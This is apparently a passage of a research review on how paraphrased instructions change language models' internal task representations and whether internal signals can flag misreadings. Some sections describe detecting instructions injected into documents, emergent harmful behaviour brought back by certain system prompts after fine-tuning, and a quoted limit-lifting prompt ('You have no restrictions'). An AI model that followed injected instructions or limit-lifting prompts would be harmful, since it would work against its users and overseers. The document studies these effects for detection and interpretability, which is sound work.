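The lens shows what information a state contains, which may differ from what the model uses. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that they may depend on information that never ranks first.

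The logit lens also assumes that intermediate vectors use the same coordinates as the vocabulary. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls this assumption the lens's main limitation. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens corrects for this with a linear map and a shift, trained separately for each layer.

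Even the tuned lens misses some heads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that a head's output may favour the answer only after a later feed-forward block transforms that output. Both lenses give such a head a low score, so activation patching is needed to distinguish it from a head that does nothing.

Hendel and colleagues had already applied this kind of projection to their task vectors. In LLaMA 13B, projecting the vector for translating French into English gave words such as "English" and "translate", which never appeared in the prompt. But projecting a task vector often gives possible answers instead of a description of the task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* conjectures that a task vector is a mixture of the prompt's examples, which would explain this result because the mixture would include the examples' answers.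 A vector for capitals that gives "Paris" and "Rome" may encode the examples more than the task.

### Heads that name the task and heads that fetch the answer

Yang and colleagues call a head whose output names the task a lexical task head. They identified these heads as follows:

1. Write a list of words that describe each task. The list for antonyms includes "reverse", "opposing" and "opposite".
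2. Run the model on many prompts for the task, and apply the logit lens to each head's output at the last token.
3. Count a match on a prompt if at least n of the head's top k tokens are on the list. The setting was one match among the top ten.
4. Keep the heads that match on at least a proportion p of the prompts. Do this separately for instructions and for demonstrations.

These are some of the results for two heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

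| Head | Prompt | Words among the top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 13, head 22 | "The antonym of push is" | "opposite", "reverse" |
| Layer 13, head 22 | "narrow: wide; avoid: confront; revoke: grant; push:" | "reverse", "opposite" |
| Layer 13, head 22 | "dog: dogs; shoe: shoes; mouse:" | "multiple" |
| Layer 16, head 25 | "The capital city of Japan is" | "cities", "towns" |
| Layer 16, head 25 | "Ecuador: Quito; England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" | "cities", "towns" |

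The demonstrations contain none of these words, so the heads cannot have copied them from the prompt. Instructions are weaker evidence because the heads could have copied words from them. With "The antonym of push is", two other heads gave only variants of "ant", which may be the first piece of "antonym". The antonym list excludes that fragment, but the list for capitals includes "capital" and "city", which several of the instructions contain.

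Other heads produce the answer itself. Yang and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if the right answer is among its top ten tokens on at least 10% of the prompts in one style. Many facts could be relevant when the query is "Japan", and Yang and colleagues propose that the lexical task heads narrow the retrieval heads' output to the fact the prompt asks for.

Earlier work on factual recall found attention heads with different roles. For prompts about an athlete's sport, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes subject heads, which attend to the athlete and can extract irrelevant facts, and relation heads, which attend to the words about sport and promote many sports at once. A lexical task head would instead promote the word "sport" itself.

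*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* uses "retrieval head" differently, to mean a head that finds information in the text of the prompt. Disabling those heads left recall of stored facts unchanged, so they are probably not the heads Yang and colleagues describe.

### What instructions and demonstrations share

On average, instructions and demonstrations shared 73% of their lexical task heads. Davidson and colleagues found much less overlap for function vectors, with only 4 of the top 20 heads shared in Llama-3.1-8B. The two results are compatible because they concern different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues found that the lexical task heads and the top 20 function-vector heads were largely separate.

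The 73% figure is limited as evidence for a shared task representation because it counts only heads that respond consistently on prompts the model answers correctly. This leaves out the failures, where the two styles might differ most. Some heads also name several tasks, as the table shows, so part of the overlap may not be specific to one task. The overlap between different tasks would therefore be a better baseline than chance.

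The third weakness is that many of the word lists describe the kind of answer, not how the answer relates to the query. By a rough count, this applies to 11 of the 17 tasks, including those whose lists contain "company", "country", "currency" or "French". A head that gives "city" would fit a request for a country's largest city as well as one for its capital. The shared heads may therefore encode only part of the task. The evidence is clearer for antonyms and plurals, where the words describe what to do to the query.

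The overlap is also weak evidence about individual paraphrases, because Yang and colleagues group all the instruction prompts together. If p is low, a head can qualify by responding to just one wording. For retrieval heads, p was 10%, and most tasks had six instruction templates, so a single template could supply about 17% of the prompts.

Base models also have lexical task heads, though fewer for most tasks. These are largely the same heads as in the instruction-tuned versions and have comparable effects. This may help explain why base models can follow instructions even though Davidson and colleagues got weak function vectors from them.

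### Patching in outputs from five wordings

To compare individual wordings, Yang and colleagues recorded what the lexical task heads produced under each one and inserted it into other prompts:

1. Take one wording of an instruction and run it with many different queries.
2. Average each lexical task head's output at the last token over these prompts.
3. Run the model on a prompt that gives only a query, such as "Japan:", and replace the heads' outputs with these averages, often multiplied by a scaling factor.
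4. Measure how often the model now gives the right answer.
5. Repeat with the averages from the other wordings and from demonstrations, keeping the same heads and the same receiving prompts.

Only the source of the outputs changes between runs. If two paraphrases made these heads encode different tasks, their averaged outputs should affect the same prompt differently. The averages from the five wordings, labelled A to E, had similar effects. The appendices plot the results as curves, one for each source, so they are better suited to showing a similar pattern than to comparing exact scores.

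This is better evidence about paraphrases than a function vector averaged over five instructions, because each wording has its own average. It is also better than a similarity score, because it shows that later layers can use the outputs from each wording to do the same task. The same test was also run on base models and two-step tasks. Those versions patched only prompts the model had failed, so accuracy without the patch was zero.

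The templates vary in how closely they paraphrase each other. For currencies, "What is the currency used by the country?" and "What currency does this country use?" are clearly paraphrases, but another template is just "Country -> Currency", which isn't a sentence. Most of the templates for musicians list four instruments to choose from, which changes the format. If the heads' outputs still have similar effects across these templates, the heads are robust to changes in format as well as wording.

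However, the experiment does not show that the complete internal states are interchangeable. It transfers only the outputs of heads selected because those outputs can be read as words for the task, and two wordings could produce different activity elsewhere in the model. Averaging over many queries removes variation between individual prompts, and scaling can hide differences in strength. The receiving prompt also contains no instruction, so the experiment doesn't test whether one wording's output could replace another's in an ordinary run.

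Patching the heads also restored performance only partly, recovering between 10% and 90% of it depending on the task. At the low end, most of what the model needs must lie outside these heads, so similar effects across wordings provide little evidence about the rest.

### Why a weak wording might fail

Yang and colleagues propose that a failing prompt often activates the right heads too weakly. On this view, two wordings can produce the same task representation at different strengths. Suppose the lexical task heads write (4, 0) into the residual stream under one wording and (2, 0) under another. Suppose also that each unit of the first number raises the score of "pull" by 2, and that the word "push" alone gives "button" a score of 5.

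| Wording | Heads' output | Score of "pull" | Score of "button" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 0) | 8 | 5 | "pull" |
| Second | (2, 0) | 4 | 5 | "button" |

The two outputs have a cosine similarity of 1, so comparing their directions would show no difference, but only the first wording leads to the right answer.

Four kinds of evidence support the account. Some correct prompts activated more lexical task heads than incorrect ones, and activated them more strongly. With more demonstrations, accuracy and the size of the heads' outputs tended to rise together, correlating positively in 14 of the 17 tasks. When Yang and colleagues patched the heads' outputs from successful prompts into failed ones and scaled them up, the model answered some of the failed prompts correctly. Stronger outputs also led more retrieval heads to find the right answer, and each head raised that answer's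 score by more.

Accuracy and head strength could be correlated without either causing the other. The correlations compare prompts with different numbers of demonstrations, and extra demonstrations show the model the layout and the kind of answer to give, which could raise both. We also can't tell from these correlations whether a poorly worded instruction activates the heads less than a well-worded one.

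Scaling up the heads' outputs is a causal test, but it can fix a failed prompt without revealing why it failed, because stronger outputs may compensate for some other problem. It would be more informative to reduce the heads' outputs in a successful prompt to the level seen in failed ones. If the account is right, the model should then start to fail. None of the four analyses includes this test.

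Venkatesh gives an example that a weak task signal doesn't obviously explain. Llama-3.2-3B received five wordings of an instruction to count a repeated word, and the right answer was 10. The table shows the model's answer and the leading number in the logit lens just before layer 26.

| Wording | Leading number before layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" version | 10 | 10 |
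| "Tally" version | 8 | 10 |
| "List first" version | 8 | 8 |
| Simple version | 8 | 8 |

The model answered with a number every time, so it seems to have attempted the right task under all five wordings. Two wordings had the same leading number before layer 26 but still led to different answers, even though that layer's feed-forward block made a contribution of the same sign for both (+1.75 and +1.06). Venkatesh doesn't propose a single mechanism for all five wordings. This is one small case, but it suggests that wordings can lead to different answers because of how the model carries out the task.

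### When a prompt suggests two tasks

A prompt can also fail because it activates the heads for another task. Yang and colleagues noticed this in the following prompt:

"Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:"

The intended task is to name a product's maker. One example pairs Siri with Apple, and a second pairs the Hwasong-6, a missile, with North Korea. But North Korea is also a country, so the second example could also fit the task of naming a product's country of origin. For the Bluesmobile, the car in *The Blues Brothers*, the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge".

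Yang and colleagues compared prompts containing the missile example with prompts that had an unambiguous one, such as "Gmail: Google", keeping the queries and the number of demonstrations the same. With the ambiguous example, fewer "producer" heads were active and their outputs were weaker, while the "country" heads were more strongly active. The ambiguous prompt therefore seems to have divided the model between two tasks, with the wrong one determining its answer.

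A second experiment used lists of numbers. In the control prompts, the examples were [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, so the rule was to choose the even number. In the ambiguous prompts, the examples were [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4, so the rule could also be to choose the first number. The model chose the even number 94% of the time with the control prompts and never with the ambiguous ones. Again, the ambiguous prompts activated fewer heads for the intended task and more for the competing one.

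Choosing the first number fits the ambiguous examples equally well, so this isn't really a misreading. The heads are also hard to interpret here, because those for "even" gave words such as "pair", "two" and "duo", which could just as easily describe a list of two numbers.

In both experiments, the ambiguity is in a demonstration, so neither shows that rewording an instruction activates a competing task. Changing "Who makes this product?" to "Where does this product come from?" could plausibly do so. But a competent reader might take the second question to be about a country, in which case the two wouldn't be paraphrases, and the model would be right to treat them differently.

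### Objections to reading tasks from words

Because Yang and colleagues chose the word lists by hand, different lists could have identified different heads. Some of the lists are loose. "Device" and "apparatus" count as descriptions of the musical-instrument task, and "earlier" and "previously" count for both the past tense and the previous item in a sequence. To check whether the choice of words mattered, the researchers had Grok 4.2 Beta, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude 4.6 Sonnet write new lists, and these identified comparable heads. They also varied n, k and p, and found that stricter criteria gave fewer heads.

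These checks make it unlikely that the results depend on one person's choice of words. They don't answer the objection that the heads name the task only because the method selects heads that do, so the fact that they produce the right words can't count as a finding. But the word lists don't guarantee that instructions and demonstrations will share so many of these heads, or that patching the heads will change the answers, so both of those results do count.

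The method may also miss task representations that don't correspond to words, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports vectors that steered models but translated into meaningless fragments, which suggests that such representations are common. If paraphrases differ mainly in these representations, the method wouldn't detect the difference.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, raises a more general problem for claims about what a head does. Disabling one head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the model worse at arithmetic with clock times, and restoring the head's normal output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Although these results suggested that the head carried the operation, it was probably carrying general context and not the instruction to add. Moving its state from an addition prompt into a subtraction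 prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but moving in a state from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338.

None of the heads that Quirke put through the full test transferred an operation cleanly. The test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task family, and it did recover known function vectors when the receiving prompt left the task unspecified. The prompt "Japan:" also leaves the task unspecified, so Yang and colleagues' positive results are consistent with Quirke's, but they may not extend to prompts that already ask for something else. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* makes a related distinction between a task's identity, which was readable throughout a prompt, and transferable representations of the task, which appeared only at certain tokens.

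An experiment on code gives some evidence that lexical task heads can override a prompt. Yang and colleagues found heads whose output translates into "Python" or "JavaScript", then strengthened the Python heads while the model was solving JavaScript problems. The model continued in JavaScript when the scaling factor was small, switched to Python 90% of the time when it was moderate, and only repeated "Python" when it was large. The repetition probably occurs because the heads' output directly raises the score of the word "Python". In the published example, the model wrote the Python code inside JavaScript comments, so the override was incomplete.

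They also tested three two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located. They identified "country" heads and "capital" heads separately, and activating them recovered 12% to 50% of performance.

Both extensions show that the heads matter beyond single-word answers and one-step tasks. However, "Python", "country" and "capital" are still one-word names for tasks or steps. Many real instructions, such as a request to shorten a letter without changing its tone or leaving out the dates, have no such name. Yang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism extends to tasks like these, where rewording can also change the meaning in more ways.

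## Whether internal divergence predicts a change of task

Rewording an instruction usually changes a model's internal states at least a little. If larger changes made the model more likely to perform a different task, researchers could predict which rewordings will do this by measuring representational divergence, the distance between the states that two wordings produce. Six studies are relevant, but none relates this distance to a measure of which task the model performed.

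### What a predictive test needs

A convincing test would need the following:

1. Pairs of real paraphrases. If two wordings ask for different things, a model that changes task between them is just following instructions.
2. A score for which task the model performed, separate from whether the answer was right. The queries have to tell the likely tasks apart. "Hot" does this for antonyms and synonyms, because the answers would be "cold" and "warm".
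3. A distance chosen before anyone looks at the outcome, including the layer, the token and the formula. A model with 32 layers offers 32 chances to find a correlation by luck.
4. A comparison within each task, since pooling tasks can create or reverse a trend, as it did for the cosines between task vectors.
5. A baseline. Anyone can compare two texts without opening the model, so an internal distance is only worth measuring if it predicts better than the distance between the texts. If the model samples its answers at random, the test also needs repeated runs of the same wording.

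Here is an invented test in which each row compares a rewording of an antonym instruction with the original.

| Rewording | Distance between texts | Distance between states | Answers that were synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.30 | 40% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0% |
| C | 0.3 | 0.10 | 5% |
| D | 0.4 | 0.20 | 10% |

Spearman correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers agree in order. The rewordings fall in the same order by distance between states as by rate of synonyms, so the correlation is 1. For the distances between texts, it is −0.2. The internal distance would be a much better predictor in this case, but four rewordings are far too few to establish this, since two random orderings of four items have a 1 in 24 chance of matching.

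Good paraphrases of a simple instruction probably rarely change the task a model performs. An adequate test would therefore need many wordings, or instructions that are easier to misread.

### Depth of change across models

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, report a correlation between internal change and output across 17 instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They varied the system prompt, which is text before the user's message that sets general rules. They combined 20 system prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond only in bullet points", with the same 100 queries. The prompts included four from each of five categories: minimal, persona, safety, format and subject area.

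A layer counted as changed if the average similarity between its states with and without the system prompt, measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), fell below 0.95. The share of changed layers, averaged over the system prompts, ranged from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. Variation in the answers was measured with ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the longest series of words they share in the same order.

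Models with a larger share of changed layers gave more varied answers, with a Spearman correlation of 0.761. Excluding format prompts, which change the wording of an answer almost mechanically, lowered the correlation to 0.645. The reported p-value for the lower correlation is 0.032, which is what 11 models would give. With 17 models it would be about 0.005, so it's unclear how many models this correlation covers.

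Each data point in this correlation is a model, not a wording. Suppose two system prompts change 60% and 70% of the layers in one model and change its output by 0.7 and 0.6. In a second model, they change 10% and 20% of the layers and change the output by 0.5 and 0.4. The first model has higher averages on both measures, which fits the correlation Usama and Chang found. Yet within each model, the prompt that changes more layers changes the output less. Six of the 17 models are Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, all with low shares of changed layers, so the sample is less varied than it looks.

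The system prompts aren't paraphrases either. "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology" and "Limit all responses to exactly 3 sentences" are different instructions, so the answers ought to differ. ROUGE-L is also a poor measure of which task a model performed. "The answer is cold" and "The answer is warm" share three of their four words and score 0.75, although one gives an antonym of "hot" and the other a synonym. Two good explanations of the same fact can score much lower.

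Usama and Chang had better grounds for their similarity threshold of 0.95, which they based on CKA scores from repeated use of the same prompt. Those scores averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. Usama and Chang report that the threshold is about 300 standard deviations below that average, but these figures give about 16, which is still ample. Thresholds from 0.90 to 0.99 ranked the models in nearly the same order. The choice of CKA matters more because CKA had almost no correlation with cosine similarity (0.03). A study that used cosine similarity could therefore have reached a different result.

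They also tested whether the changed layers affect the output by restoring layers to their state without the system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, restoring the five most changed layers altered the amount of code in the answers more than restoring the five least changed layers did. This supports a causal role for the changed layers. But a layer that hardly changed has little to restore, so we would expect a small effect there anyway.

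Usama and Chang's results for safety prompts show that a measure of depth can miss the content of an instruction. Some prompts told the model to refuse certain requests, while another read "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." Both kinds changed the same layers by similar amounts, with a correlation of 0.997 between their profiles. Usama and Chang conclude that the prompts engage identical computational pathways, but the profiles only measure how far each prompt moves the states from the baseline. If the baseline is 0, states of 1 and −1 are equally far from it, yet a later layer could still treat them as opposites.

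Safety prompts changed only 7.3% of layers on average, compared with 50.3% for personas. This may be partly because the queries covered facts, reasoning and creative writing, which gave the model little to refuse. Even where CKA was close to 1, a linear classifier could identify the category of system prompt from the change in the states, with an average accuracy of 97.8% across layers. The classifier may have learned to recognise the 19 individual prompts rather than their categories, but either way, instructions can change the states detectably even when the divergence is small.

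### Similar states and recurring behaviour

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) come closer to a proper forecast in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* because they compared prompts within the same model. They studied a side effect of fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples). For instance, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

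One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example. The model then mostly behaves well when the instruction is absent, but some other prompts bring the harmful behaviour back. Earlier work found that even "You write secure code" could do this, although it has little in common with the training instruction.

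Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on five sets of harmful advice, producing a separate version for each set. They then tested whether internal states predict which prompts bring the behaviour back:

1. Average the final-token states over all the training examples, including the malicious instruction. This average is the reference.
2. Put a new system prompt before a set of questions and record the final-token states before the model answers. Average their cosine similarity to the reference.
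3. Put the same system prompt before eight different questions, sample 50 answers to each, and have another language model judge how many are harmful.
4. Repeat this for 18 system prompts, and correlate the similarities with the rates of harmful answers.

On average, the 7-billion-parameter versions gave harmful answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the malicious instruction. A second experiment trained models to answer in another language and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always capitalize your responses", then tested 20 system prompts to see which ones made the models use capitals again.

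As a baseline, Kwon and colleagues used a separate model to measure how similar each system prompt's text was to the training instruction. These are the Spearman correlations with behaviour:

| Behaviour | Model | Similarity of states | Similarity of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Harmful answers | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

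The states predicted behaviour better than the texts did in every case. The two measurements used different questions, so shared questions cannot explain the correlation. Kwon and colleagues also avoided the problem with pooling by calculating the correlations separately for each training set and then averaging them.

The main weakness is the choice of layer. The researchers picked the layer where similarity correlated best with behaviour, out of 28 in the smaller model and 48 in the larger one. If they used the same system prompts to pick the layer and to calculate the final correlations, those correlations are too high. A caption refers to held-out prompts, but the description of the method doesn't explain how they separated these from the rest.

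For capital letters, the best layers were also at the end of the models, where the final-token state mostly reflects the next token. Similarity there may show only that the model is about to write in capitals. The result for harmful answers is more informative because the chosen layers, 16 and 32, were well before the end.

Kwon and colleagues did not test paraphrases, since their system prompts differ widely in meaning, from "You give bad advice" to "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless assistant". The outcome was also a trained habit, not a choice between tasks. Finally, they measured closeness to a context they already knew would produce the behaviour. The distance between two paraphrases is less informative, because an internal state can differ from the state for "give the antonym" in many directions, only some of which lead the model to give synonyms.

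### When internal measures and outputs come apart

The counting prompts that Venkatesh gave Llama-3.2-3B are much closer to real paraphrases. One asks "How many times does the word 'apple' appear in the following list", and another tells the model to "Tally the occurrences". For two of the five wordings, the logit lens showed the same leading number just before layer 26, but the model gave different answers.

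The results are similar when the other three wordings are included, which makes five wordings and ten pairs. Four pairs had the same leading number before layer 26, and one of those four led to the same answer. The other six pairs had different leading numbers, and one of those six led to the same answer. Comparing the leading numbers of two wordings therefore gave almost no help in predicting whether their answers would match.

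After layer 26, the leading number matched the final answer for four of the five wordings. But the model has only 28 layers, so by then the state probably reflects the answer itself.

Much earlier, after the feed-forward block of layer 11, the leading number was 14 for the three wordings that failed and something else for the two that succeeded. This could be an early sign of trouble or a coincidence. If three of the five wordings share a leading number, there is a one in ten chance that they are the three that failed, and there are many layers in which such a match could appear.

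The leading number is a very crude measure of a state that contains thousands of numbers. Two states can have the same leading number and still differ in ways that affect later layers, which also use information from the other tokens. So Venkatesh's results don't show that the same complete state produced two answers. They also include no task shift that divergence could have predicted.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a fuller measure of the state in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*. While a model writes, it stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token in every layer. The keys determine how much weight an attention head gives each token, and the values are what the head copies.

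They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a system prompt describing a terse nurse and asked it why a sourdough starter had died. As it answered, they replaced some of the stored keys and values with those from another run, in which the model played Priya, an anxious graduate of a coding course. They then measured three things:

- how much closer the state at layer 28 was to the average state for Priya than to the average for the nurse, with positive numbers meaning closer to Priya
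- how many phrases typical of Priya, such as "um" and "oh no", appeared per 100 words
- the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which falls when the text repeats itself.

| Layers replaced | Shift towards Priya | Typical phrases per 100 words | Share of different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.96 | 24.8 | 0.65 |
| 9 to 20 | 3.83 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21 to 31 | 4.09 | 10.5 | 0.39 |

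The internal shifts were nearly equal, but the texts were very different. Replacing the middle layers produced a recognisable Priya with varied wording. Replacing all the layers produced more of her typical phrases, but also repetition such as "three months, three months, three months". Replacing the late layers produced the most repetitive text.

The direction of the internal shift still matched the persona in the text in all six conditions where Sun and colleagues measured it, but its size didn't predict how well the model expressed that persona. When they replaced only layers 1 to 8, the state stayed closer to the nurse (−1.38), and almost none of Priya's phrases appeared. The same happened when they shuffled or shifted the positions of the nurse's own keys and values. A persona isn't a task, but a measure of internal divergence might similarly detect a change of task without predicting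 how well the model performs it.

The keys and values from Priya's run also carried information about the words she had already written, and this information could have caused the shift. Sun and colleagues tested this by having both runs process the same words, so only the system prompts differed. Replacing the middle layers still produced a shift of 3.60. In this version, replacing all the layers produced a larger shift than replacing the late ones (2.83 versus 2.42) but far fewer typical phrases (3.3 versus 9.2 per 100 words).

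Sun and colleagues also report that the values in the replaced layers closely matched Priya's whether or not her persona appeared in the text. They acknowledge that this adds little, because the experiment had copied those values in. The study covers one model, one pair of personas and one question, with ten answers of at most 50 tokens per condition. Many of Priya's typical phrases are hesitations, so text that is becoming incoherent can look more like hers.

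### Changes in an agent's written reasoning

A model that works in several steps could begin the same way under two wordings and diverge later. Zhang and Guo (2026) studied this in *AgentDiff* using agents, here meaning language models that write out their reasoning and sometimes choose actions before giving a final answer. They reworded mathematics and general-knowledge questions by paraphrasing the whole question or replacing words with synonyms. For comparison, they changed only the presentation, by reordering sentences, changing the layout or adding an irrelevant sentence.

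Rewording the question changed the final answer more often than changing its presentation did. With edits matched for size, the difference averaged 19.7 percentage points across 68 combinations of model, benchmark and prompting method, and it was positive in 64 of them. The score measures whether each answer matches the agent's own answer to the original question, so it doesn't separate a change of task from an arithmetic mistake.

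Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the question. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote most of them, and a 7-billion-parameter model checked that the answer should stay the same. When another model rejudged 1,486 of the study's decisions, the two judges agreed only moderately, and rewording had the larger effect in just 20 of 36 combinations.

Zhang and Guo then examined 1,800 runs of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which they had left out of the main comparison. Rewording usually left the agent's first action unchanged, but its later thoughts were less similar to the original ones than after a change of presentation, by 5.6 percentage points at the second step and about 9 points at the third and fourth. Zhang and Guo call this "stealth divergence" and describe intermediate states and representations drifting apart.

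These "states" are the text of the agent's written thoughts, not activations inside the model, so the results provide no direct evidence about internal representations. Rewording a question could lower the similarity between these texts just because the agent repeats the new words, whereas changing the layout leaves the question's words the same.

The drift also came with few extra changes of answer. In this model, rewording changed the answer 1.1 percentage points more often than changing the presentation did on arithmetic and general-knowledge questions, and 0.4 points more often on harder mathematics. Runs with more drift could still have been more likely to end in a different answer, but these averages give little reason to think so.

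### Understanding the task and carrying it out

Maiti and Chowdhury's *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* has the best set of paraphrases of the six studies. They wrote one instruction and three rewordings that kept every requirement. The model had to classify a news article into one of four categories and return the result as JSON, a structured text format, with short quotations from the article. They tested eight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 articles and ran each wording three times.

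Most models chose nearly the same categories under every wording, but some often failed to produce valid JSON. The table shows the two clearest cases.

| Wording | Qwen2.5-7B: valid JSON | Qwen2.5-7B: same category as original | Llama-3-8B: valid JSON | Llama-3-8B: same category as original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6% | – | 94.7% | – |
| First paraphrase | 31.2% | 94.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |
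| Second paraphrase | 97.9% | 95.4% | 27.8% | 91.9% |
| Third paraphrase | 30.9% | 95.3% | 96.0% | 93.9% |

Random sampling can't explain drops this large. When Maiti and Chowdhury ran the original wording three times, Qwen produced valid JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of articles and kept the same category for 97.7%. But Olmo-3-7B, which agreed with its original category only 20% to 35% of the time after a paraphrase, gave the same category in all three runs of the original wording for only 34% of articles. Most of its instability may therefore have nothing to do with paraphrasing.

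If only complete, valid answers counted, Qwen would appear to fail badly on the first paraphrase, even though it usually did the classification as before. In one example, it did the right task, correctly labelling a story about the Ryder Cup "Sports" and supplying the quotations, but left out the brackets around a list. A test of task shifts would need to score the classification and the format separately, as this study does.

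Maiti and Chowdhury also report "execution agreement", which they define as both outputs meeting all the requirements. The rate is about 70% for Mistral-7B, but only 43% of its answers to the original wording met the requirements. The rate must include some pairs in which both answers failed, so the separate figures for JSON and categories are more useful.

The second paraphrase disrupted the format in Llama but not in Qwen, and the third did the reverse. The distance between the texts is the same for both models, so it can't explain why they failed on different wordings. The distance between internal states could, because each model has its own states. But Maiti and Chowdhury recorded only the outputs, so it is still unknown whether the wordings that disrupted the format also changed the states most.

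## Whether internal signals could flag a misread instruction

A detector for misread instructions could be useful even if nobody can explain why a wording fails. It would need an internal signal that appears before the model answers and differs depending on whether the model has interpreted the request correctly or as a different task. Researchers could look for such a signal in at least four ways.

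| Detector | What it needs | Extra cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the states that several paraphrases produce | Reliable paraphrases and a threshold | Reading each paraphrase |
| Compare the state with stored vectors of known tasks | A library of vectors and independent knowledge of what the user wants | Almost nothing |
| Train a probe to predict failure | Many requests labelled with whether the model failed | Almost nothing |
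| Translate the state into a description of the task | A second language model trained to describe the first one's states | Writing a description and checking it against the request |

### Comparing several paraphrases

The first detector would work as follows:

1. Write five paraphrases of the request, by hand or with a language model.
2. Run the model on the original and each paraphrase, stop before it answers, and record the residual stream at a chosen layer and token.
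3. Measure the distances between the six states.
4. Raise an alarm if the states are further apart than usual for requests of that kind.

Comparing a model's internal representations of paraphrased requests takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything. With five paraphrases of a 200-token request, the model reads 1,000 extra tokens, which it can process in parallel. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, comparing answers instead would mean writing 5,000 extra tokens one at a time.

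There is little evidence that internal signals could flag a misread instruction. The studies that relate internal distance to behaviour did not measure which task the model performed, and the cosine similarity between two templates' task vectors barely predicted whether a vector would transfer. A large distance between two internal states can also be harmless if later layers use both states in the same way.

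A more serious problem is that the model may misread every paraphrase in the same way. Suppose a user asks for a list of dates "with the earliest last", and the model defaults so strongly to chronological order that it puts the earliest first however the user words the request. The six states could then be very similar, and the detector would miss the error, because agreement shows only that the model reads the paraphrases consistently, not that it reads them correctly. The problem is worse if the same model writes the paraphrases. It might reword the request as "put these dates in chronological order", and the states would then agree because the paraphrases contain the mistake.

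### Comparing the state with a reference

A detector based on stored vectors avoids this problem because its reference comes from outside the request:

1. For each known task, average the model's states over many prompts that it answered correctly.
2. Record the state for a new request.
3. Find the stored vector that is most similar to it.
4. Raise an alarm if that vector belongs to a different task from the one the user wants.

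The last step is the hardest because the detector needs information about what the user wants that doesn't come from the model's reading of the instruction. An application with a "translate" button has that information, but its developers can also test the button's instruction in advance, so they have less need for a detector. In an open conversation, the request is usually the only evidence of what the user wants. The detector could instead flag internal states that don't resemble any stored task, but it would also flag every new task.

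The stored vectors may not match the new request even when the model has read it correctly. Task representations depend on how the task is presented, which Davidson and colleagues take as a sign that monitoring every form of prompt in the same way will be hard. A detector that reads unsteered states may also miss part of what determines the model's behaviour, since task vectors steered models successfully on some tasks where no decoder could find the right answer in those states.

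Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, got much better results by comparing the model's state with its own earlier state. They wanted to detect "task drift", in which a model departs from the user's request because a document it is processing contains other instructions. They recorded the state at the last token of the input, first with the request alone and then with the document added, and subtracted the first from the second. A linear classifier then used the difference to predict whether the document contained an inserted instruction.

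The classifier's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen document with an inserted instruction a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. In six models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the classifier reached an AUC of at least 0.99 at the best layer. On a harder private set of about 13,000 examples, its AUC was 0.934 without retraining and 0.989 with it.

In one of their tests, some documents told Phi-3 3.8B to answer a question, while others worked a similar question into the text, as in "you may be wondering". The AUC for telling the two apart was about 0.6 in the two earliest layers tested and about 0.99 in the three later ones. The later states therefore seem to distinguish a question addressed to the model from one that is just part of the text.

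This is good evidence that internal states can reveal an additional instruction, but it does not carry over easily to misread requests. A second version of the detector measured the distance between the two states, and the distances were comparable whether or not the model carried out the inserted instruction. The detector therefore responds to the presence of an instruction rather than to a change in what the model does. It also relies on the model having understood the user's request. If the model misread the request at the start, the mistake would be in both states, and subtracting one from the other could remove it.

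### Predicting failure with a probe

A probe needs no reference state, because it learns from past successes and failures:

1. Run the model on many requests and record whether each answer was acceptable.
2. Record the state at the end of each prompt, before the model answers.
3. Find the direction in these states that best separates the successes from the failures.
4. Score new requests along this direction, and raise an alarm when the score is low.

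In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) tested this on four models with up to 13 billion parameters. They combined 100 writing tasks, such as writing a résumé, with five types of constraint, such as including or avoiding certain words. A simple program could check whether a model had followed the constraint.

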